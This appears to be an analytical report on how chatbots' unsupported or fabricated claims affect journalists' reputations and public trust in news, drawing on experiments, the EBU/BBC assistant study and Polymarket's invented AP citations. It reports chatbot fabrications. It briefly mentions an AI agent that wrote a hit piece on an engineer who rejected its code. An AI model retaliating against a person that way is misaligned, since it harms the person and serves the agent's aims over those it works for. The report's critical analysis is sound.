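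In principle, Objection's process came closer to a fair verdict than a chatbot's passing remark does. Each case concerned a particular statement, the author could reply, and Objection promised in its launch announcement to publish the whole record, including documents and rebuttals. D'Souza also told SAN that he had made the algorithms public. But an investigation typically lasted about three days, which gave a reporter little time to find five-year-old notes, and a reporter on holiday could miss it entirely.

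D'Souza's main argument was that journalists can damage a reputation without due process, while their subjects need years and a fortune to respond. He said in the announcement that the Gawker case took ten years and millions of dollars, whereas Objection could settle a dispute in 72 hours. *The website putting journalists on trial* (Roush, 2026) reports that he told Baum many journalists have more power than billionaires, some of whom had phoned him in tears over a single article. The argument about cost is stronger for people who aren't billionaires, because someone with modest savings might find $2,000 for a ruling but could never pay for a libel trial.

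He also argued that AI would be more consistent than human judges, who get tired and hungry and may favour attractive defendants. In *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* (Parmar, 2026), he cited a paper by two University of Chicago legal scholars in which an AI model relied on precedent 99% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. The scholars rejected the conclusion that the model was the better judge. They wrote that it decided cases like a law student, while human judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They were also testing how the model applied law, whereas Objection's models had to work out what had happened, often from incomplete evidence, and skill at following precedent helps little with that.

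Using several models as a jury is sensible if they make different mistakes. Suppose five models each reach the wrong verdict 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6%. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 20%, and the extra models add nothing except an appearance of agreement. Khan and colleagues found that when models had strong preferences among news outlets, their rankings were strongly correlated, perhaps because they had learned from much the same web pages. Their twelve models were mostly small ones, and Objection's jury may have been more varied. Without published tests of the jury on cases with known answers, nobody outside the company could tell.

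### Anonymous sources and paying customers

Much of the criticism of Objection concerned anonymous sources. Salon (2026) faulted the system for rewarding documents and on-the-record statements and discounting other evidence. D'Souza had suggested that information from a source who cannot be named should not count. Salon pointed out that the reporting on Watergate and on torture at Abu Ghraib prison relied on anonymous sources.

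Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, told SAN something similar about national security reporting. Chris Vlasto, who used to run investigations at ABC News, said the network's lawyers and standards staff vet stories that use confidential sources and require corroboration. An editor can ask a reporter who her source is, but an outside tribunal can't check the source unless she reveals the name, so a challenge pressures her to reveal it.

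D'Souza replied that going on the record is better, and that people can easily hide behind anonymity. Anonymity does sometimes protect a source who is lying or settling a score. But when SAN asked about an Iranian dissident who might be killed for speaking openly, he said only that he admired people with the courage to speak publicly. He did not deny that Objection could deter whistleblowers.

If a report rests on confidential interviews, the public record may contain no documents about it whether it is right or wrong, so the lack of documents isn't evidence either way. A fair system would need a verdict between true and false for these cases, such as "unproven on public evidence". The models could not fairly call the claim false or lower the reporter's score for it.

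Charging for challenges creates a different problem. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called Objection "a recipe for chilling press freedoms" and for sending mobs to harass journalists, though she doubted that anyone would take its rulings seriously. Courts charge far more, as D'Souza could fairly answer, but they rule on one dispute without turning the result into a grade for the reporter's career.

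Challenged articles are a poor basis for grading a journalist because customers choose the ones that annoy them. Suppose a reporter has written 1,000 articles, ten of which contain a serious error. Customers challenge five, and the tribunal correctly finds errors in three. A score based on those rulings would put her error rate at 60%, when the true rate is 1%. A colleague who writes about gardening could be just as error-prone and never face a challenge. A random sample of each reporter's work would avoid this, but customers have little reason to pay for one.

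Objection took its site down in late May, about six weeks after the launch. D'Souza told Parmar that the team decided to rework the site because many customers had asked for more complex investigations and were willing to pay much more for them. On the page that replaced the site, Objection gave "feedback" as the reason and promised a rebuilt service based on primary sources. The closure came shortly after Parmar interviewed D'Souza, but Parmar's article doesn't show that the interview caused it. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports that Objection has reopened.

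## How such claims damage a journalist's reputation

Objection at least emailed reporters before it ruled on their work. When a chatbot gives someone an unsupported answer about a journalist, nobody tells her, and usually only that one user sees it. A private answer may seem unlikely to damage anyone's reputation. The argument that it can has four premises:

1. Someone other than the journalist reads the claim.
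2. The claim changes what that person thinks of her.
3. The change affects how people treat her.
4. A later correction does not undo the damage.

If nobody else reads the claim, believes it or acts on it, her reputation costs her nothing. If corrections work, the damage is temporary.

### Who reads the answer

Several of the best-known false claims came to light when journalists asked chatbots about themselves or their books. Peter Hasson, Matt Taibbi and Martin Bernklau were each the first known reader of the claims about them. Reading the claims themselves could not harm their reputations, and most people who have since heard of the claims probably learned of them from articles that said they were false. Charlie Savage's Grokipedia entry was more exposed because anyone could open the page.

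A journalist who objects to a newspaper article can read it, and the newspaper knows roughly how many copies it sold. A chatbot's answers about her vary by chance and with the wording of the question, so she can't read everything it has told people, and she doesn't know how many people have seen it. Krueger and Osler (2025) add in *AI Gossip* that companies deliberately tailor answers to each user, partly through memory features that draw on earlier conversations. Kevin Roose learned of the hostile answers about him only because readers sent him screenshots.

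An illustration with invented figures shows how little she can find out. Suppose people ask a chatbot 20,000 questions a year about a journalist, and one answer in 500 contains a false insinuation:

20,000 × 1/500 = 40 readers a year

If she asked the chatbot about herself 20 times, she would have about a 4% chance of seeing the insinuation (1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.04). She would need to ask about 350 times to have a 50% chance.

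Her own test could also miss the insinuation completely. Suppose only 80 of the 20,000 questions ask about her "controversies", half of the answers to those contain the insinuation, and no other answer does. It would reach 40 readers, but she would never see it if she typed only her name and newspaper.

People who look up a particular reporter often have a reason, such as deciding whether to believe her story or agree to an interview. The opinions of forty such readers may therefore matter more to her than those of forty random subscribers, though forty is a tiny audience for a newspaper.

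People can also publish a chatbot's private answers. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, describe a clickbait website that quoted Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist, on whether AI could replace an actor in the Harry Potter films. Binns did not recall speaking to the site, which also wrongly placed him at Cambridge. He and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model wrote the quotation. More people could see the misattribution once it was published, but Binns could also point to the page and dispute it.

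Krueger and Osler worry that criticism can spread from one chatbot to another through training data, with nobody to object that it sounds implausible. Their main example is Roose. Baldur Bjarnason had suggested that the chatbots' complaints about him came from human critics, but Krueger and Osler believe they did not. Neither account traces the complaints to particular documents, so the case is weak evidence that chatbots pass criticism to one another.

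### Whether readers believe it

An accusation can damage a person's reputation even when nobody states it outright. In 1981 Daniel Wegner and colleagues published experiments in which people read newspaper headlines about individuals. Some headlines stated that a man was linked with the Mafia, some asked whether he was, and others denied it. *There was not, they did not*, a later article on how people remember denials, reports that both the questions and the denials gave readers a worse impression of the man than neutral headlines did. They may have done as much damage as the direct accusation.

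One explanation draws on Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), who argued in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that observers who hear a leading question infer that the questioner has evidence. A user who reads that a reporter "has faced questions over sourcing" may likewise infer that somebody had grounds to ask.

*Innuendo and pointing suspicion in news coverage can fuel conspiracy theories* (2018) describes a University of Exeter study of around 1,000 people, in which implication alone significantly increased belief in false facts. Even praise can imply criticism. Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske (2012), in *The innuendo effect*, studied listeners who hear something positive about one of a person's qualities and infer something negative about another. If a user asks whether a reporter is accurate and the chatbot answers only that she is friendly, the user may wrongly infer that she is inaccurate.

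The findings on headlines and news coverage may not apply to chatbots. A newspaper reader can assume that an editor thought the question worth printing, whereas no editor reviews a chatbot's answer. But chatbot users choose the subject themselves, so they may pay more attention than someone glancing at a headline.

Experiments suggest that AI-generated text can also change people's minds. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on four publicly debated issues, some with an AI-written summary at the top. People who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy support closer to its position than people who saw none. The size of the shift depended on how familiar they were with the issue and how much they trusted AI. A search for a reporter's name can produce the same kind of page, though opinions about a stranger's honesty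 may not shift in the same way as opinions about a policy.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that misleads them. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. People in a pretest got only 47% of the questions right, about what they would get by guessing, much like a reader who knows nothing about the reporter.

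When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, participants quickly learned which chatbot to trust. They accepted advice from a chatbot that had always been right 67% of the time, and from one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Like the participants without feedback, a user who asks about a reporter's honesty usually never learns whether the answer was right.

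Those chatbots were instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary chatbot describing a reporter. The same limit applies to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). In its four studies, participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The studies show that people can come to believe false allegations in conversation with a chatbot, but a passing insinuation in a short biography would probably have less effect.

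People sometimes resist an AI's accusations against a person. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether strangers' accounts of events such as car accidents and surgery were true. Participants saw each account beside a verdict from a fictitious lie-detection program. The more confident the verdict was, the less likely they were to follow it, especially when it classed the account as a lie.

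Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people's overconfidence in their ability to spot lies. They also suggest that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, and that calling someone a liar has negative social consequences. These factors could protect a journalist from a chatbot's accusation. But the participants had the stranger's own account, while a user who asks about a reporter may have nothing to compare with the answer. A mild remark about sourcing is also harder to reject than a flat accusation of lying.

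### Doubts, disclaimers and fluent answers

A false claim may do less damage when users doubt it, as they sometimes do because chatbots are known to make mistakes and companies print warnings beside the answers. When ChatGPT produced a false embezzlement claim about the radio host Mark Walters, a court found that the journalist who received it did not believe it.

Two recent studies support the objection. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that some participants read before at least three exchanges with a model trying to change their views. As the title indicates, the warning helped. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), participants who received the stronger of two treatments rated a chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, a modest effect. Their general trust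 in chatbots fell by only 0.10. A user who thinks a chatbot has a political slant may therefore discount its criticism of a reporter but still rely on it for other things.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) appears to contradict these results. Participants read arguments for a policy, with a label attributing them to an AI model or a human expert, or with no label. The AI label did not make the arguments less persuasive, but it described the model as an "expert", which is closer to an endorsement than a warning. Together, the three studies suggest that people discount AI text when they have a reason to distrust it, and that knowing AI wrote it may not be enough.

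The standard disclaimer appears beside true and false answers alike, so it gives users a general reason for doubt but cannot help them tell which sentence about a reporter to disbelieve. Participants in the experiments were warned just before the conversation, when they were likely to remember the warning, but a regular user may have stopped noticing the disclaimer at the bottom of the screen months ago.

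People can also remember a claim after forgetting why they doubted it. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues studied the "sleeper effect", in which a message from a source with low credibility persuades people less at first but loses less of its force over time than one from a credible source. Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, similarly describes how readers at first doubt headlines that begin with words like "Shocking" but eventually come to believe the claims. A chatbot user could likewise remember vaguely that there was a problem with a journalist's sourcing after forgetting that the claim came from a chatbot. These findings concern persuasive messages and headlines, and chatbot users may keep their doubts for longer.

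Repetition may also strengthen a claim, because people tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In *A catastrophic media failure?*, Majin (2019) used this effect and the innuendo effect to interpret news coverage of Donald Trump and Russia, but did not test them in an experiment. That coverage ran for more than two years, long enough for the same reader to see a claim many times. Most people probably ask a chatbot about a given reporter only once or twice, so repetition is likely to matter less unless the claim also appears on websites or in search summaries.

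Some critics have the opposite worry, that chatbots are unusually convincing because they write fluently and cite sources. Jones and colleagues found some support for this. Conversations with a chatbot persuaded participants substantially more than simply being told which answer it recommended. In another experiment, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were ordinary participants, not professional persuaders, so the gap could partly reflect how well each side argued.

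Krueger and Osler argue that people are prone to trust chatbots, which write with an air of authority and have access to far more information than their users. Chatbots asked about Roose often gave basic facts about his career before criticising him. Gemini, for example, added the unsupported remark that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". Readers who recognise the opening facts as correct may trust what follows. A link could have a similar effect, since few people open links. Both effects are plausible, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues did not test them.

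### What it costs the journalist

Even if a reader believes the claim, the journalist loses something tangible only when somebody treats her differently. The documented losses so far have come mostly from fighting the claims. Savage spent time getting Grokipedia's errors fixed. Bernklau hired a lawyer, and his real work became harder to find when chatbots blocked his name. Nieman Lab reported that the answers had also "horrified him". The University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*, a summary of Krueger and Osler's argument, lists humiliation, anxiety and distress among the harms. These are different from damage to a journalist's reputation, and she can suffer them even if nobody else ever reads the claim.

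Lost work and lost stories are mainly feared rather than documented, and the journalist might never know they had happened. Someone thinking of leaking a document to a court reporter might first ask a chatbot about her. If the answer hints that she invents quotations, that person may never call. A potential source like this is especially likely to rely on the chatbot, because asking the reporter's colleagues about her could reveal the leak.

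Editors and employers can do more checking. An editor who has worked with a reporter for ten years has much better evidence than a chatbot's remark and would probably ignore the remark. An editor choosing between two unknown freelancers has less evidence and little time, and might quietly pick the one the chatbot didn't criticise. Freelancers are therefore probably more vulnerable than staff reporters, and new journalists more vulnerable than those with long records.

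Krueger and Osler point to evidence that automated judgements can matter in other settings. A group of mostly Black and Hispanic renters sued SafeRent, whose software screens prospective tenants, arguing that it discriminated against them. SafeRent settled and agreed to stop using the algorithm. But landlords used that software specifically to choose tenants, whereas a chatbot's remark about a reporter has no formal role unless an employer gives it one.

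Harassers do not need to believe a claim to use it. Someone who already dislikes a reporter can ask a chatbot a leading question, then post a screenshot of the damaging answer with the question cropped out. Swann and colleagues warned that people's answers to leading questions may mislead even observers who hear the whole exchange, because respondents try to cooperate with the questioner. Copilot's false accusations against Bernklau came with his real address and phone number, which would have made it easy for a hostile reader to find him.

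The size of the practical risk depends on how many readers act. To continue the illustration, suppose that half of the 40 readers believe the insinuation and that one in twenty of those does something about it:

40 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1 person a year

The harm to a journalist depends on who believes the claim. She loses almost nothing if a reader decides not to share her articles, but a great deal if an editor decides not to hire her or a source decides not to give her an important document. The average loss can therefore be low even when a few losses are serious, and a survey of typical users would probably miss those few.

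An experiment about a scientist suggests how an accusation might affect other professionals whose work depends on being believed. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2015), in *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, told some of 185 participants that a university ethics committee had demanded the retraction of a scientist's article. Participants then rated, from −5 to +5, whether the scientist was trustworthy, whether they believed the findings and whether the scientist should receive more funding. The average rating was about −0.2 among those who had read the accusation and +1.5 among those who had not. Reporters might suffer a similar drop, but an ethics committee's formal demand is much stronger evidence than a chatbot's insinuation, and the participants had no real money to award.

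### Whether a correction repairs the damage

Greitemeyer and Sagioglou then told one group of participants that the scientist had been wrongly accused. That group's average rating rose from −0.16 to +1.85, slightly above the +1.63 from people who had never heard the accusation. Part of the rise could have come from learning that the scientist had published an article, which the comparison group did not know. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou designed a second study, with 358 participants and a fictitious scientist, to address this problem. They concluded from the two studies that clearing a researcher restores their credibility.

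Corrections often work only partly. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which people read that a waterworks had closed because a company dumped toxic chemicals. A later passage states that there is no evidence against the company, yet readers still blame it to some extent. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

The evidence on claims about people is mixed. In *Did he or didn’t he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, each with about 300 participants, who read 27 short statements about a fictitious man called John. Some participants read one statement describing serious misconduct, and some of those read a later statement retracting it. The table compares John's average likability, on a seven-point scale, with his rating from people who had read nothing bad about him.

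| Claim about John | Without a retraction | After a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| He had an affair with his best friend's wife | −0.74 | −0.15 |
| He kicked his dog hard in the head | −1.51 | −0.31 |
| He cut down his neighbours' tree | −0.69 | +0.08 |

Only the retracted claim about the dog had a statistically detectable effect, about a fifth of the original damage. The combined results were inconclusive, compatible with either no lasting harm or a small lasting effect that samples of this size would often miss.

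Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, found more persistent damage. They showed American participants simulated social media posts that accused fictional candidates of misconduct, sometimes followed by posts refuting the accusation. In both experiments, with 437 and 517 participants in the main analyses, people rated candidates with refuted accusations about half a standard deviation lower than candidates nobody had accused. In the second experiment, the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation among the 402 people analysed two days later. Participants were also less likely to choose candidates with refuted accusations in imaginary elections.

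Participants remembered the accusations better than the refutations, but forgetting does not seem to explain the lower ratings, which persisted even when Cohen and colleagues counted only the cases in which people correctly remembered both.

It is unclear why candidates fared worse than John or the scientist. Accusations may last when they fit what people already believe. Mickelberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a corrected allegation continued to hurt a politician only among supporters of the opposing party. If the same is true for journalists, corrections would work least well on readers who already distrust a reporter's newspaper. But Cohen and colleagues' experiments gave few cues about the candidates' parties, and participants' own politics made no difference, so prior hostility cannot be the whole explanation.

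Insinuations may be harder to correct than outright accusations. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* reports a study in which people who had to infer the connections themselves formed inaccurate stories that were especially hard to correct later. The study concerned journalism, but a chatbot's insinuation, which is already awkward for a reporter to deny, could be just as hard to correct.

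All of these experiments also made correction easier than it would be for a journalist. The researchers knew who had read the accusation and gave those same people the correction, often within minutes. The journalist in the illustration doesn't know who her 40 readers are, so most of them might never see a correction, even if it worked perfectly on everyone who read it.

She could publish a denial, but if 10,000 people read it, at least 9,960 of them would be hearing of the accusation for the first time. Wegner's experiments suggest that a bare denial in a headline could leave some of them with a worse opinion of her than if she had stayed silent. A fuller explanation might work better. Mickelberg and colleagues note that corrections of false news reports are more effective when they supply another cause, such as arson in place of a company's negligence. A court reporter could explain that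 the chatbot had confused her with the defendants in her stories, giving readers a reason for the false claim other than her own conduct.

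## How such claims affect trust in reporting

A reader who believes a chatbot's false claim that a court reporter invents quotations may stop trusting her articles. If she has exposed a wrongful conviction, the claim may also harm the public, because readers who believe it may dismiss the story even though every quotation in it matches the court transcript.

Trust is a reader's willingness to believe a journalist or a report, and trustworthiness is whether the journalist or report deserves to be believed. A fall in trust is harmful only when people stop believing reporting that deserves belief. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories, of which 90 are sound and ten are badly wrong. A reader who believes them all is mistaken about ten. If the reader learns to spot the bad ones, they believe only the 90 sound stories and make no mistakes. But if a false rumour about the paper leads the reader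 to reject 30 sound stories while still believing the ten bad ones, they believe 70 stories and are mistaken about 40.

Trust fell in both cases, and a poll asking how much people trust the news would not show which kind of fall had occurred.

Chatbots could reduce trust in reliable reporting in three ways. An unsupported claim about a reporter can discredit her stories. A chatbot can attribute an invented article or review to a real outlet. People who keep catching chatbots in errors may also start to doubt every source, including reliable ones.

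A false claim about a reporter affects only readers who believe it, whereas general doubt would grow among readers who notice errors. An invented article can do harm in both groups, because people who believe it think the outlet published it, and people who follow the link and find nothing may suspect the outlet deleted it.

### How far distrust of one reporter spreads

An accusation against a person probably lowers belief in that person's work, as Greitemeyer and Sagioglou's experiment about an accused scientist suggests. Participants gave ratings only about that scientist, so the experiment cannot show whether they also lost faith in other scientists.

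How much an unsupported claim about a reporter reduces trust in her story should depend on how much of the story rests on her word. The loss of trust is probably greatest for investigative work that relies on confidential sources and smallest for a report that links to a published court judgment.

A single accusation gives readers little reason to distrust the whole press. A reader who knows of 100 reporters, two of whom made up quotations, would estimate that 2% of reporters do this. One more case would raise the estimate to 3 out of 101, or about 3%. Real readers may generalise much further, particularly if they already dislike the press.

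An experiment could measure whether a chatbot's false remark about a reporter also reduces trust in her newspaper and the press in general. Researchers would show all participants the same articles, some sound and some faulty, and show half the participants the remark. They would then ask how much participants trusted the reporter, her newspaper and the press, and check whether the remark made people worse at telling the sound articles from the faulty ones. No one appears to have published such a test of chatbots' claims about journalists.

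### The public broadcasters' test

There is much better evidence on how chatbots misrepresent news outlets. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a test with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Before each question, the broadcasters asked the chatbot to use their reporting where possible.

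Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. They also looked for editorialisation, which means adding words that imply a judgement the cited source does not make.

"News Integrity in AI Assistants", a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news, and some kind of problem in 81%. Significant problems were most common in sourcing, affecting 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for context.

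| Chatbot | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant problem would have been considerably lower, at about 34%. In 54% of its answers, Gemini named a source but linked to a different one or to none. No other chatbot did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have done this because it was asked to use a particular broadcaster's reporting. People who ask about the news without naming an outlet might therefore see this fault less often.

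Some of the errors could make a broadcaster look partisan. Perplexity credited the German news programme Tagesschau with describing Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary as authoritarian, but the report it cited contained no such description. Copilot took a politician's praise of NATO from an interview with Czech Radio and presented it as fact. A reader who disagreed with either view might blame the broadcaster for bias that the chatbot introduced.

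Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity altered a union leader's words and apparently made up two other quotations.

Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also invented links, some of which pointed to the broadcasters' own websites. NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, worried that readers who followed these links on polarising topics might think it had removed articles without explanation. In other answers, chatbots falsely told users that a broadcaster had no coverage of a subject, as ChatGPT did with the German broadcaster ZDF and the World Cup.

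The test has limits as evidence about trust. The raters worked for the organisations whose reporting the chatbots used, so they knew the material well but also had a stake in the results. None of the 30 questions was designed to test what chatbots write about individual reporters. A correct answer can also have a significant sourcing problem, for example when the link beside a true statement leads to the wrong page.

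Chatbots were already improving by then. The share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The comparison is rough because the BBC used paid versions of some chatbots in the first test, and it evaluated 362 answers in that test and 237 in the second.

No repeat of the full study appears to have come out in 2026, although DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* mentions that the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis. The closest recent equivalent comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, which put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff scored repeated answers to 22 questions, including some on voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot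 repeated the main falsehoods around the more sensitive topics. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and the chatbots were inconsistent in attributing claims to sources.

### Whom readers blame

Readers lose trust in an outlet over a chatbot's error only if they blame the outlet for it. In a BBC survey published alongside the broadcasters' study, 42% of British adults said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. The EBU and BBC also say that audiences hold both AI companies and news brands responsible for such errors.

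If people act as they predicted, this distrust is undeserved, because the outlet's own reporting has not changed. But people often predict their own behaviour badly. Someone who spots a mistake in a summary might open the article, find that the reporter got it right and blame the chatbot. Readers also have to notice an error before it can make them distrust the outlet. Just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Those readers may be the least likely to check a summary, and so the most likely to believe the outlet published whatever it contained.

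An outlet's name can also make a chatbot's answer more convincing. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in Britain. When people completely trusted the source an AI answer cited, more than 90% trusted the answer. This fell to about 25% for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted, and to around 10% for one they completely distrusted. Ipsos ran the survey for a trade body of online publishers, which has an interest in showing that AI companies depend on its members. The finding is also a correlation, and people who are generally trusting may account for part of it.

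A false accusation that might seem doubtful from a chatbot alone could seem well established with a respected newspaper's name beside it. Gemini attached the names of well-known newspapers to the false reviews of Peter Hasson's book, and the American activist Robby Starbuck alleges in a lawsuit that Google's AI invented news articles about him. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), another article on the same survey, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so many would not find out that an article was invented.

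### Polymarket's invented news stories

Fabricated citations can also appear on public web pages. Polymarket, a website where people bet on current events, displays AI-written news timelines below its betting odds. In August 2026 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, published an analysis of these timelines. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket calls itself News 2.0. Its AI is feeding users fabrications* reports that a timeline for the 2028 presidential election falsely said that the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running. The entry carried the Associated Press (AP) logo and a link to an AP page that did not exist. An entry dated six weeks later falsely said that her campaign was badly short of money and again cited a nonexistent AP page, with her name misspelled in the link.

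The Tow Center downloaded more than 65,000 entries from 152 betting markets, each with at least $1 million at stake. It found most of the errors in election markets, including more than a dozen citations of non-existent AP stories in the presidential election market. Almost a third of the markets with AI-written entries contained links that cited the AP but did not lead to real AP articles. This is a share of markets, not entries, so a market with thousands of good entries could be included because of a few bad links.

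Polymarket's chief executive has called the site "the global truth machine", and a partnership puts its betting odds in the Wall Street Journal. Both may encourage people to read the timelines as news. Readers who trusted the AP could have believed the false story about Ocasio-Cortez. The dead link could also have seemed like evidence that the agency had quietly withdrawn a report, especially to readers who already suspected it of political bias.

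The timelines establish that Polymarket published fabrications under the AP's name, but they cannot show how many people read them or whether anyone thought less of the AP afterwards. The fabrications also concerned a politician and a news agency, so they are evidence about false attribution, not about insinuations against individual reporters.

### Whether people come to doubt everything

The EBU's media director argued that people who do not know what to trust end up trusting nothing, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. If so, frequent chatbot errors could damage trust in outlets the chatbots never mentioned.

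Surveys suggest that people still trust some sources more than others. The Reuters Institute found that 37% of people trust most news most of the time, while only 20% trust news from chatbots. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of people who don't use them. Users therefore trust chatbots more despite being more exposed to their errors, although this could be because people who distrust chatbots avoid using them. In the Ipsos survey, trust in an AI answer also varied greatly with the source it cited.

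Each of these surveys covers one moment, and general doubt could take years to develop. A better test would follow the same people over time and record which errors they noticed and which outlets they later stopped believing.

### What the fall in trust can show

Trust in news has fallen while chatbots have spread, but these figures do not establish that chatbots caused the fall. The University of Oxford reports that trust, at 37%, is the lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, and that it fell in 29 of 48 markets in the latest survey. The sharpest falls were in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. Parts of Asia and Latin America also had some of the fastest growth in chatbot use for news, but Ireland does not fit that pattern, and trust in any of the four countries could have fallen because of politics or changes in its own media.

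The American figures are a reason not to read too much into such trends. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026), which draws on Gallup polls, reports that trust in the mass media between 1997 and 2026 was highest in 1998 and 1999, at 55%. It had fallen to a record low of 28% by 2025. That decline began more than 20 years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

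Then trust rose to 33% in September 2026. Over about the same year, the share of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15% in Pew's surveys. Chatbot use grew during both the earlier fall in trust and the recovery, so the timing alone doesn't show that chatbots caused the fall.

Politics is a more likely explanation for the recovery in trust. Fischer reports that trust among Republicans rose from 8% to 22% while trust among Democrats fell from 51% to 50%. Chatbots would have had to affect the two parties very differently to produce that result.

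Americans have also lost confidence in many institutions besides the press. Saad (2026) reports in Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* that average confidence in national institutions was below 30% in 2026 for the fifth year in a row. That run began in 2022, so its causes were already present when ChatGPT came out, and they may also explain some of the distrust of news.

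None of this rules out a small effect from chatbots, because national polls could easily miss one. Roughly 3% of people worldwide ask chatbots about the reliability of news sources. Suppose that in one year a tenth of them receive an unsupported criticism, and half of those lose trust in the news generally:

3% × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15%

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, 20 times as large as this 0.15-point effect. Yet in a country with 50 million adults, 0.15% would be 75,000 people. The inputs to this estimate are invented and could be far too high or too low, and no study appears to have isolated the effect of chatbots' claims about journalists on trust in the news. The documented cases therefore support a plausible way for such claims to lower public trust, but they do not show that this has happened.

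### Deserved criticism and newsroom errors

Some distrust of reporting is deserved, and newsrooms have made their own mistakes with AI. In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about an AI agent that had written a hit piece on an engineer who rejected its code. The article quoted a named source as saying things that an AI tool had invented. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site took the article down two days later and then fired the reporter.

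Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the invented quotations "a serious failure of our standards". The editors reviewed the site's recent work and found no other cases. If a chatbot reported the retraction and linked to the note, its criticism would be supported, and a reader would be sensible to check the site's quotations more carefully afterwards. If the chatbot wrote that Ars Technica regularly invents quotations, that would go well beyond the evidence.

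Criticism can improve reporting when it identifies a specific fault that editors can fix, which a vague remark that a reporter "has faced questions" does not do. Chatbots would also lower trust in the more honest outlets if they counted every retraction against the outlet that published it, because outlets that hide their errors leave no retractions for chatbots to find.

Chatbots may also direct people towards good reporting. In the summer of 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote questions based on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The test shows that chatbots can help people tell sound reports from false ones, although state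 propaganda is an easier subject than a regional reporter's record because journalists and fact-checkers have often already examined it.

Some readers follow a chatbot's links to check a story or its source. If the links work, even an answer with doubtful claims might lead them to read more of the original reporting.

The balance may change as chatbots improve. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’*, reports that Narayanan expects many common errors to become rarer. He thinks chatbots could become a default source of facts within ten years, though he does not think this is inevitable. He compares them to Wikipedia, which people once distrusted and many now treat as authoritative.

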